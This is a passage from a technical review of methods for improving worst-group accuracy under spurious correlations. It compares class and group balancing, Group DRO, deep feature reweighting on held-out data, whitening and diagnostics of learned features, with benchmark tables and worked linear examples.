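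The mixture in the table combines subsampling with upsampling. It first discards part of the larger class, until that class is, say, three times the size of the smaller, and then draws balanced batches from the remaining data. For CivilComments at 3:1, this keeps about 91,500 of the 238,500 non-toxic comments and uses each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, compared with nearly eight times under full upsampling. The mixture beat every other form of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it did worse than subsampling but greatly reduced the collapse. Drawing unequal batches from the full dataset worked less well. The same patterns appeared with two other families of image network.

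These results conflict with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who found class subsampling ten points worse than ERM on CivilComments and advised against it. They trained for at most 7 epochs on text, compared with 20 in the other study. They also describe the four coarse groups as the ones for training Group DRO, so they may have scored their models on the finer groups. The disagreement is unresolved, so a user with similar data should test class subsampling before relying on it.

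The effect of network size on worst-group accuracy also depended on class balancing. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had found in 2020 that widening a ResNet lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that, with pretraining and the right form of class balancing, larger models usually did better, by up to 12 points among those that fitted their training data and up to 40 among those that did not. With no balancing, or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse.

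### What newer work has changed

Research since 2025 has mostly extended these findings to new data. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) again reports that weighting and upsampling collapse and that the mixture does better. This master's thesis is more a restatement than an independent check, because Zhang also worked on the 2024 experiments.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods, including ERM, on three datasets where the shortcut is the source of a text, such as the hospital that a clinical note came from. In training, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the researchers reversed this relation at test time. They tried 16 random settings per method and ran the best with five seeds. Worst-group accuracy averaged 65% for subsampling, 64% for upsampling, and 57% for both ERM and Group DRO. Simple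 balancing again did best, and discarding examples worked about as well as repeating them, perhaps because the imbalance was mild enough that equalising the groups takes weights of only about 0.6 and 2.5. On the hardest task, predicting mortality, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Group DRO has done less well in recent work than it did on MultiNLI. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points for the main labels compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this drop to its group weights, which react to noise in single batches and spread over groups that are not persistently hard. Their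 version smooths each group's loss over time, gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and caps that weight. It raised F1 on all four Llama models. So far the evidence comes from the method's inventors and one dataset, but anyone running Group DRO can check for noisy group weights by plotting $q_g$ over time.

### Choosing what to balance and how

Group balancing is the better choice when the training data have group labels and the shortcut is strong. Class balancing leaves shortcuts such as the link between bird and background intact. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the best class method averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy, against 78.8% for the best fixed group method. Where only class labels exist, class balancing is still worth trying if one class is rare. It has no effect on data like MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size.

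The size of the smallest group then guides the choice of procedure. Subsampling is worth trying first when it leaves enough data to fine-tune a pretrained network, because it needs the least regularisation and is the least sensitive to when training stops. For group balancing, enough can be very little: 224 images sufficed on Waterbirds, and subsampling CelebA keeps 5,548 of 162,770. For class balancing, the mixture is safer if the larger class may contain a small group that subsampling would thin out.

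Upsampling makes sense when discarding data would leave too little, or when a network must learn most of its features from the training set. It requires early stopping or strong regularization, and a validation set large enough to show when worst-group accuracy begins to fall. Weighting has the same weakness and noisier gradients, so it is useful mainly where a balanced sampler is hard to implement, and then with a small learning rate. Group DRO is worth the extra hyperparameter when groups differ in difficulty as well as size, or when the shortcut is mild and full balancing overcorrects. Retraining only the last layer on held-out data avoids much of this instability because the rest of the network stays fixed.

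The most useful details for judging a published gain are how the researchers chose the stopping epoch and whether they chose the ERM baseline's the same way. A curve of worst-group accuracy over the whole run is even more useful, because an upsampled model can score very well at its best epoch but no better than ERM at its last.

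## Retraining only the last layer on held-out data

A classification network has many layers that turn an image or text into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that turns those features into class scores. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the whole network by ERM, then discards the final layer and fits a new one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The balanced data is used only to fit a logistic regression, which is far easier to regularise and tune than a full network.

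### The procedure

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set. This stage needs no group labels and no early stopping.
2. Remove the final layer, run every held-out example through the remaining layers once, and save the features. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 per image.
3. Standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the held-out data. Apply the same shift and scale to test data.
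4. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this balanced subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of coefficients.

For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$, step 5 minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|,$$

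where $S$ is the balanced subset, $z_i$ holds the standardised features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An average of linear functions is itself linear, so the final network is no larger than the original. On Waterbirds each subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images, and on CelebA 4 × 182 = 728.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out set with each of seven strengths, chose the strength that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted the layer on the whole set.

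DFR needs group labels for CelebA's 19,867 validation images, whereas Group DRO needs them for the 162,770 training images as well. Labelling can still be slow when a group is rare. Blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set, so an annotator labelling random images finds one in about every 109. Using class labels to look only at blond people reduces this to about 18 images per man, since 5.7% of the blond people in the training set are men.

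The first stage takes as long as ordinary training, but it can be skipped if a trained network already exists. After that, trying a new penalty means refitting 2,049 parameters instead of more than 23 million. Group DRO, by contrast, requires retraining the whole network for every setting. With 1.2 million ImageNet images, refitting the last layer took minutes on one GPU once the features were saved.

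### A two-feature example

DFR relies on the claim that ERM networks do learn the core feature, but that their last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. A small linear model shows how refitting can correct this. Let $y=+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, with both equally common. The core feature $x_c$, which summarises the bird's shape, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 0.4. The shortcut $x_s$ is $+1$ over water and $-1$ on land, and it matches the label for 95% of the training birds. If the two features are independent given the label, the log-odds of "waterbird" are

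$$\frac{2}{0.4}\,x_c+\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,x_s \;=\; 5\,x_c+2.94\,x_s,$$

and a logistic regression with enough data finds these weights. Take a waterbird on land with a slightly unclear shape, $x_c=0.5$. Its log-odds are 2.5 − 2.94 = −0.44, so the model classifies it as a landbird.

In balanced data the background matches the label half the time, so the shortcut's weight becomes $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$. The same bird now has log-odds of 2.5, or a 92% probability of "waterbird". The table also includes a refit on partly balanced data.

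| Birds on their usual background in the refit data | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Accuracy, unusual background | Accuracy, usual background | Average, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 2.94 | 74.2% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.39 | 87.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |

The core feature's weight stays at 5, but its share of the total weight rises from 63% to 100%. Average accuracy on the training mix falls because the background helped predict the label there. Partial balancing raises worst-group accuracy by 13 of the 20 points available and lowers average accuracy by less than one point.

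### Do ERM networks contain the core feature?

The earlier test with plain grey backgrounds supports the claim for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images with backgrounds and 94.0% when the backgrounds were replaced with grey. They also found that the network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Scores add in the same way in the linear example, which explains why changing the final weights can have such a large effect.

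A harder test used handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own colour. When colour matched the class in 95% of training images, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When it matched in 99.5% of them, refitting raised accuracy from 0.0% to 80.4%. A network trained on images with no link between colour and class reached 94.5%.

Refitting can succeed even if ERM did not learn the core feature from the labels, because a network may have general features that happen to suit a new task. To test whether ERM had learned the core feature, the researchers built images with a digit in the top half as the shortcut and a harder object in the bottom half as the core feature. They trained some networks on the full images and others on the digits alone, then refit the last layer of each. When the shortcut was right 95% or 99% of the time, refitting worked better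 for the networks trained on full images, so those networks had learned something about the harder object. When the shortcut was always right, this advantage largely disappeared for two of the three kinds of object, clothing and vehicles. The case for DFR is therefore strongest when training includes at least a few exceptions to the shortcut or starts from a network with good general features.

### Benchmark results

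The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy on the training mix in brackets. The Group DRO figures come from earlier papers.

| Benchmark | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

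DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three benchmarks and trails it by 3 points on MultiNLI. Its gains over ERM range from 9 to 41 points, but this ERM baseline was not tuned for worst-group accuracy. Against the tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues, the gains would be 7 to 9 points on every benchmark, though the two studies may have used different groups for CivilComments.

DFR has the practical advantage of needing little tuning in the first stage. Refitting the last layer of one Waterbirds network trained with a larger weight penalty raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. Across eight first-stage settings, the refitted networks scored between 88.0% and 93.1%.

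Retraining more layers did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% after retraining the last layer, 87.2% after retraining the last two and 83.0% after retraining the last block of layers, probably because a few hundred balanced images are too few to fit so many parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by refitting the last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class fell modestly, from 14.8% to 11.2%.

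Texture bias was harder to correct. ImageNet networks often classify an object by its surface texture, and only 21.4% of a ResNet-50's decisions followed shape when the two conflicted. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on a mixture of ordinary and altered images kept accuracy at 74.5%, with 30.6% of decisions following shape. The last layer can only reweight the features the earlier layers provide, and whether those features are good enough must be tested separately.

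### Held-out data against reused training data

Refitting the last layer on a balanced part of the original training set would not require a held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with refitting on held-out data, and added a third version that excluded the rare groups from the first stage of training but included them in the refit.

| First stage | Refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
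|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | Training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| All training data | Held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training data without rare groups | Training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Memorisation probably explains the difference. A network that has fitted its 56 training images of waterbirds on land may recognise them by incidental details that new images lack. The features of those 56 images then already separate them from the landbirds, so a last layer refitted on them can classify them without relying much on the bird's shape. Plots of the features support this explanation: the rare groups' features differed between the training and test sets when the first stage had been trained on those groups, but matched when it had not.

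Someone with few rare examples and no separate held-out set can use the approach in the last row, which keeps all the rare examples out of the first stage and uses them only for the refit. On CelebA, a network trained without blond men in the first stage scored 89.0% after the refit, compared with 80.7% for one trained with them in both stages.

Retraining the last layer on held-out data does not always work better than retraining it on the training data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) also tried both in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. On MultiNLI, DFR on held-out data scored 78.2% and group subsampling on the training features scored 73.1%, but on CelebA DFR scored 81.0% and subsampling 87.6%. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and its validation set has 182, so having more rare examples may sometimes outweigh the harm from memorisation.

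The balancing method may matter too. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA's validation set, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with balanced subsets and 67.7% with balanced draws from all the data. They attribute the difference to subsampling. However, the version with balanced draws also used a different optimiser and lacked DFR's L1 penalty and averaging over ten fits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subsampling.

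### How the first stage affects the features

If ERM features are good enough, training the whole network with a specialised method should add little once the last layer has been refitted. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, by applying DFR to networks trained with ERM, class weighting, group weighting or Group DRO.

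On Waterbirds, the refit raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to about 90%. After the refit, no specialised method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points on any dataset. The best Group DRO networks gained nothing from DFR, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO's success seems to come mostly from better last-layer weights, which DFR obtains with less computation.

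The same experiments help explain why early stopping matters so much for balanced training of the whole network. Worst-group accuracy often fell late in training, but DFR could recover most of it. The core feature was still present, though the last layer had come to rely more on the shortcut. Strong weight penalties also improved the last layer more than the features. On CelebA, the network trained with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it.

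Architecture and pretraining had much larger effects. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with average accuracy on the training mix. A large ConvNeXt, a newer type of image network pretrained on more data, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. DFR is therefore hard to compare with another method if the two start from different pretrained networks.

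Pretraining is essential for small datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when the network started from random weights, DFR scored only 53.9% on Waterbirds but 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images.

### Held-out size and regularisation

The most important property of a held-out set is the number of examples in its smallest group, since this determines the size of every balanced subset. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice. Researchers set aside a fifth of the training images for the refit on Waterbirds and use half of the validation images on the other benchmarks. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. The official validation set has 133, which gives DFR a large advantage.

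Holstege and colleagues removed this advantage by using a Waterbirds validation set with the same mix as the training data. With that mix, 1,199 images include about 14 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset has only 56 images. DFR scored 82.3% in their experiments, more than ten points below the original result. Other training details also differed, but the lower score is a better guide to what DFR achieves on a small dataset without extra examples from the rare groups.

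Small groups also make tuning unreliable. Half of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 66 waterbirds on land. If the true accuracy in that group is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a two-point difference between penalties may be due to chance. The final refit uses the whole held-out set, so a fair estimate of worst-group accuracy requires a separate test set.

The L1 penalty is necessary because, with 2,048 features and only 532 images, some linear rule almost always separates the classes perfectly, often by using features irrelevant to birds. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Without the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 87.7% on Waterbirds instead of 92.9%, and 86.0% on CelebA instead of 88.3%. Averaging several fits reduces the dependence on a few hundred randomly chosen images. On CelebA, one fit scored about 85% and the average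 of three scored 88.6%, but further fits added little. For their ImageNet tests, which had plenty of data, they used an L2 penalty or none.

### Should every group count equally?

Equal shares remove the link between shortcut and label, but they also make the result depend heavily on a few rare examples. Holstege and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts, by an amount $\Delta$. Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ be the first group's share of the training data, $p_{\text{te}}$ its share in the population of interest, and $p$ the share of the total weight that it receives. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, their expected loss simplifies, apart from a constant, to

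$$\underbrace{\Delta^2\,(p-p_{\text{te}})^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\cdot\frac{(p-p_{\text{tr}})^2}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is smallest when the weights match the target mix, and the variance is smallest when every example has the same weight. The best choice lies between them:

$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}.$$

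Suppose the common group makes up 90% of the data, the target is equal shares, $\Delta=\sigma=1$ and there are 99 features. With 1,000 examples, $\eta=1.11$ and the rare group should receive 29% of the weight instead of 50%. With 10,000 examples it should receive 46%. Equal shares are therefore a good target for large samples but too extreme for small ones.

The formula applies to average loss over the target mix, not directly to worst-group accuracy in a classifier. Holstege and colleagues therefore used a separate validation set to search for the best group weights for classifiers. With these weights, DFR's worst-group accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on MultiNLI, and barely changed on CelebA. Across five weighting methods and three datasets, the search significantly improved the measure being optimized in 12 of 15 cases, at a lenient 10% significance level. The weights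 should be tuned for the measure that matters in use, because optimizing average accuracy can harm the worst group. For group subsampling on CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, went further and learned a separate weight for each example. Their method, GSR, holds out part of the training set, for instance 10%, without group labels, and trains the network on the rest. It then alternates between two steps. First it refits the last layer on the held-out examples with their current weights. Then it measures each group's loss on a small target set with group labels, and changes the weights to lower the loss of the groups that are doing badly. The effect of example $i$'s weight $w_i$ on the target loss is

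$$\frac{dL_{\text{target}}}{dw_i}=-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the refit's loss. If the value is negative, a larger weight on that example would reduce the target loss. Computing $H^{-1}$ is practical because only the last layer changes.

GSR averaged 82.5% worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks, against 81.5% for DFR. It gained 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments, tied on Waterbirds and lost 1.3 on CelebA. The best models did not give groups equal total weight, and the large gain on MultiNLI fits the earlier suspicion that full balancing overcorrects when a shortcut is mild. Weighting examples individually also offers some protection against labelling errors. When Qiao and colleagues gave wrong class labels to up to 40% of the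 held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR reduced the weights of the mislabelled ones.

Equal shares are a sensible starting point because they need no extra tuning, and Hill and colleagues say they are often close to the best choice. With only a few dozen rare examples or a mild shortcut, one or two mixes between the held-out mix and equal shares are also worth trying. Choosing between mixes requires labelled data that was not used in the refit, since Qiao and colleagues found that using the same examples to learn weights and select a model easily led to overfitting.

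### Frozen pretrained encoders

Many users now skip the first stage and train only a linear layer on the features of a large pretrained network, the encoder. This encoder has not been fitted to the labels in the user's training set, so the main objection to reusing training data for the balanced refit no longer applies. The refit can then use all the rare examples except those needed for tuning and testing.

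The drawback is that the encoder may represent the core feature poorly. On CelebA, DFR scored 73.1% with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, compared with 88.3% after fine-tuning on CelebA. A larger encoder closed much of this gap. Izmailov and colleagues obtained 88.3% on CelebA with a frozen ConvNeXt, against 92.2% for their best fine-tuned network. On Waterbirds, another ConvNeXt scored 94.0% frozen and 94.3% after fine-tuning. Its pretraining data included labels for many of the same bird species, so the Waterbirds result is weak evidence of how frozen encoders perform on unfamiliar subjects.

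A linear layer on frozen features can also favour a shortcut because of its scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analysed this for layers with an L2 penalty. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the change in log-odds for a move of one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then proportional to

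$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background direction has 25 times the variance of the bird direction, using the background to produce the same effect on the log-odds incurs only 1/25 of the penalty. DFR standardises each feature, but this does not fully solve the problem. If 100 standardised features all respond partly to the background and have pairwise correlations of 0.5, each has a variance of 1, but their shared direction has a variance of 50.5.

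Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It needs no group labels. The 2026 paper reports better robustness on standard benchmarks, including when whitening is added to DFR. In its simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still clearly beat ordinary fitting when there were more.

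The core and shortcut features in these simulations had little noise, with variances of 0.01. For a limiting case with more noise features than examples, the paper's formula implies that the shortcut has about 2% as much influence as the core feature at that noise level. If both noise variances were 0.4, the figure would be 42%. Whitening removes the preference for large-scale features, but a shortcut that adds information about the label still receives weight unless the data are balanced. Whitening also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is unstable with 2,048 features and a few hundred examples, so the researchers shrink extreme variances before whitening.

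Some encoders can classify images without a fitted layer. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, can do this by comparing an image with the name of each class. *From What to How* (2025) found that this text-based approach was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. It was much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with images that contained misleading text. When class names are clear, it is a convenient baseline for judging a balanced refit's worst-group accuracy, because it doesn't require training a classifier.

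## Judging whether the learned features are good enough

Refitting the last layer fails if the frozen network gives two birds of different kinds the same features, because no choice of weights can then separate them.

Refitting can also fail when the features contain the needed information but a linear layer can't extract it. Let $c=\pm1$ stand for the bird's shape and $s=\pm1$ for the background, and suppose the network outputs only $s$ and the product $cs$. Multiplying the two recovers $c$, but a linear layer can only compute $a\,s+b\,cs+d$. For the two waterbird groups this gives $a+b+d$ and $-a-b+d$, which must both be positive, so $d>0$. For the two landbird groups it gives $a-b+d$ and $-a+b+d$, which must both be negative, so $d<0$. No weights meet both conditions, so the layer will misclassify at least one group however much balanced data it is trained on.

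### When training spoils the features

In practice the damage is usually partial. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed linear networks that mix the core feature $x_c$ with the shortcut $x_s$ before the last layer. If the network has room for only one feature, ERM in their model produces

$$z=\alpha x_c+(1-\alpha)x_s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ measures how loosely the label follows the core feature, for instance because of labelling errors, and $\sigma_s^2$ measures how loosely the shortcut follows the label. Training therefore favours whichever feature has the less noisy relation to the label. Once the shortcut no longer tracks the label, $x_s$ is pure noise, and a refit can only rescale $z$, including its noise. If the core signal has variance 1, the squared error after the refit exceeds the unavoidable $\sigma_c^2$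 by $r/(1+r)$, where $r=\sigma_c^4/\sigma_s^2$. With $\sigma_c^2=0.1$ and $\sigma_s^2=0.4$, the excess is 0.02. With the two values swapped, it is 0.62, compared with 1.0 if the feature is ignored altogether.

The effect also appears in real networks. Ye and colleagues flipped some of the Waterbirds labels in the training and held-out data but kept the test labels correct. With no labels flipped, retraining the last layer on features fine-tuned on Waterbirds gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points higher than retraining it on the original ImageNet features. With 10% flipped, the fine-tuned features gave accuracy 5.5 points lower. They were already worse at 6%, just above the 5% of training birds on the unusual background. On CelebA, the benefit of fine-tuning shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. The study used only two groups, defined by the shortcut, so its accuracies are not comparable with four-group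 results.

### A test of the features

Comparing a few classifiers on the same test data shows whether the features are the problem:

1. Set aside test data with enough examples of every group, and record the frozen model's accuracy on each group with its original last layer.
2. Fit a new linear layer on group-balanced held-out features, and record the same accuracies.
3. Retrain the whole network on balanced data, by group subsampling or Group DRO, and record them again.
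4. If the network started from pretrained weights, repeat step 2 with the features it had before fine-tuning.

| Worst-group accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refit far above the original layer and close to full retraining | The features are adequate and the old last layer was at fault |
| Refit close to the original layer, both far below full retraining | The core feature is missing or tangled, or the refit had too few examples |
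| All three close together | The old layer was already good, or no method found the core feature |
| Refit below the refit on pretrained features | Fine-tuning damaged the features |

To test whether poor features or too few examples limit accuracy, one can refit the last layer on half of the balanced data. If held-out accuracy is higher with all of the data than with half, more examples should help. Accuracy on the refit data is not informative, because the new layer can fit a few hundred images almost perfectly.

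Izmailov and colleagues used the first three comparisons. Waterbirds fits the first row of the table, because refitting the last layer on ERM features matched Group DRO. Chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the chest drain used to treat it, fit the third row. Refitting often helped little, which they take as a sign that the original last layer already weighted the features well.

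Step 4 shows that a model can do well on Waterbirds with little training on it. A ResNet-50 with no earlier training on the dataset scored 88.2% after a refit, compared with 92.9% with fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

Comparing a refit with full retraining can also miss a weakness that both share. On satellite images, ERM and the balanced methods produced features of similar quality, but a stronger pretrained network raised worst-region accuracy from about 42% to 50.6%.

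### Skin images where the shortcut remains

A refit can raise worst-group accuracy and still leave the classifier using the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Nearly half of the benign ISIC lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and no malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for the held-out set and 479 for the test set. They then applied DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50, with 60 held-out images per group and five seeds.

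| ISIC group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a worst-group gain of 21.5 points because they use "worst group" for the group that ERM classified least well. Under the usual definition, the gain is 13.3 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch become the worst group.

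This gain may have little to do with patches. Under ERM, pasting a patch onto malignant lesions made almost no difference to accuracy, so patches can hardly explain why the network missed a third of them. Class imbalance is a more likely cause, since only 11.7% of the training images are malignant, compared with half of the refit data. A shift towards predicting cancer would also explain the losses on benign lesions.

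After the refit, the network did 12.8 points better on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without one. Since only malignant images have pasted patches, the new layer may have learned to treat the pasting itself as a sign of cancer. Equal group counts do not prevent this kind of new shortcut.

The evidence that DFR still uses the original shortcut comes from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. In some benign images, the refitted classifier's maps highlighted mainly the lesion but also part of the patch. Le and colleagues also examined single units in the feature layer. Some responded only to lesions, and others, to which DFR gave zero weight, responded to patches or image edges. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed units, even though it set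 96% of the last layer's weights to zero.

These maps show how a shortcut can survive a refit, but not how often or how strongly it affects predictions. Le and colleagues show only a few examples and acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. A more direct test would be to edit the patch out of an image and measure the change in log-odds.

Their Waterbirds results allow a rough estimate. Under ERM, moving from the usual to the unusual background lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for landbirds and 23.7 for waterbirds. After DFR, the gaps were 4.2 and 2.5 points. This reduction fits the finding of *Complexity Matters* (2024) that last-layer retraining works by reducing reliance on the part of the network that carries the shortcut. Some of the remaining gap may come from birds that are harder to see against certain backgrounds.

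### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the problem. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which is the final linear layer. Their method, counterfactual retraining, works as follows:

1. Make two versions of each training batch: a clean one, in which the shortcut says nothing about the label, and a skewed one, in which it nearly always matches the label.
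2. Train one network on the clean batches.
3. Alongside it, train a second network that shares some blocks with the first but updates its other blocks on the skewed batches.
4. Measure the second network's error on clean test images.
5. Repeat with clean and skewed data exchanged.

Let $E_c$ be the error of a fully clean network, $E_s$ that of a fully skewed one, and $E_{sc}$ that of a network whose early blocks learned from skewed data and whose later blocks learned from clean data. $E_{cs}$ is the reverse. For the early blocks,

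$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{E_{sc}-E_c}{E_s-E_c},\qquad \text{encoding}=\frac{E_s-E_{cs}}{E_s-E_c}.$$

Forgetting is the share of the added error that remains because the early blocks fail to pass on the core feature. Encoding is the share that would disappear if the early blocks had never learned to promote the shortcut.

Neither encoding nor forgetting was confined to one block. In the experiments with a digit watermark on small photographs, a single skewed block in an otherwise clean network caused at most 10% of the added error, and a single clean block in an otherwise skewed network removed at most 76% of it. Early blocks contributed more to encoding and late blocks more to forgetting, but the pattern varied. Networks encoded the watermark fairly early and gender in CelebA mostly in the block just before the last layer. A fix aimed at one layer is therefore unlikely to suit every dataset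 and architecture.

The same experiments show how much of the added error disappears when only the final part of a network trained on skewed data is retrained on clean data. The ranges cover the four pretrained networks, and almost every image in the skewed data contains a shortcut.

| Dataset and shortcut | Last layer only | Last two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, digit watermark | 76–81% | 92–97% |
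| Waterbirds, background | 67–80% | 92–97% |
| CelebA, gender | 67–88% | 93–99% |

For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 18.2% with skewed training and 2.1% with clean training. Using clean data for only the last layer lowers the error to about 7.4%, and using it for the last two blocks lowers it to about 2.8%. The last layer is therefore the best single place to intervene, but up to a third of the error added by skewed training comes from earlier layers.

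These figures depend on having as much clean data as the original training set, and the blocks adapted to each other throughout training. That explains the apparent conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' CelebA result, where retraining more layers on only a few hundred balanced images reduced accuracy.

If late layers discard part of the core feature, a linear classifier might recover it from earlier ones. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected useful features from all layers before the balanced refit. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, another set of skin images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, a gain smaller than the reported spread between seeds. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so this is worth trying only after an ordinary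 refit has given disappointing worst-group accuracy.

### Refitting with eight rare examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared corrections on much smaller datasets. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The ninth, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had 1,205 training images. They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset from random weights and applied every correction to it.

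The comparison includes DFR, Group DRO and three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC estimates the direction in feature space that represents the shortcut and projects it out. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's decision, asks a teacher for the correct labels, and adds to the training data the images whose true class has not changed. The accuracies below are averages over the nine datasets, and methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

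| Method | Mean of group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | A few epochs, the fastest |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | Hundreds of epochs, under two hours |
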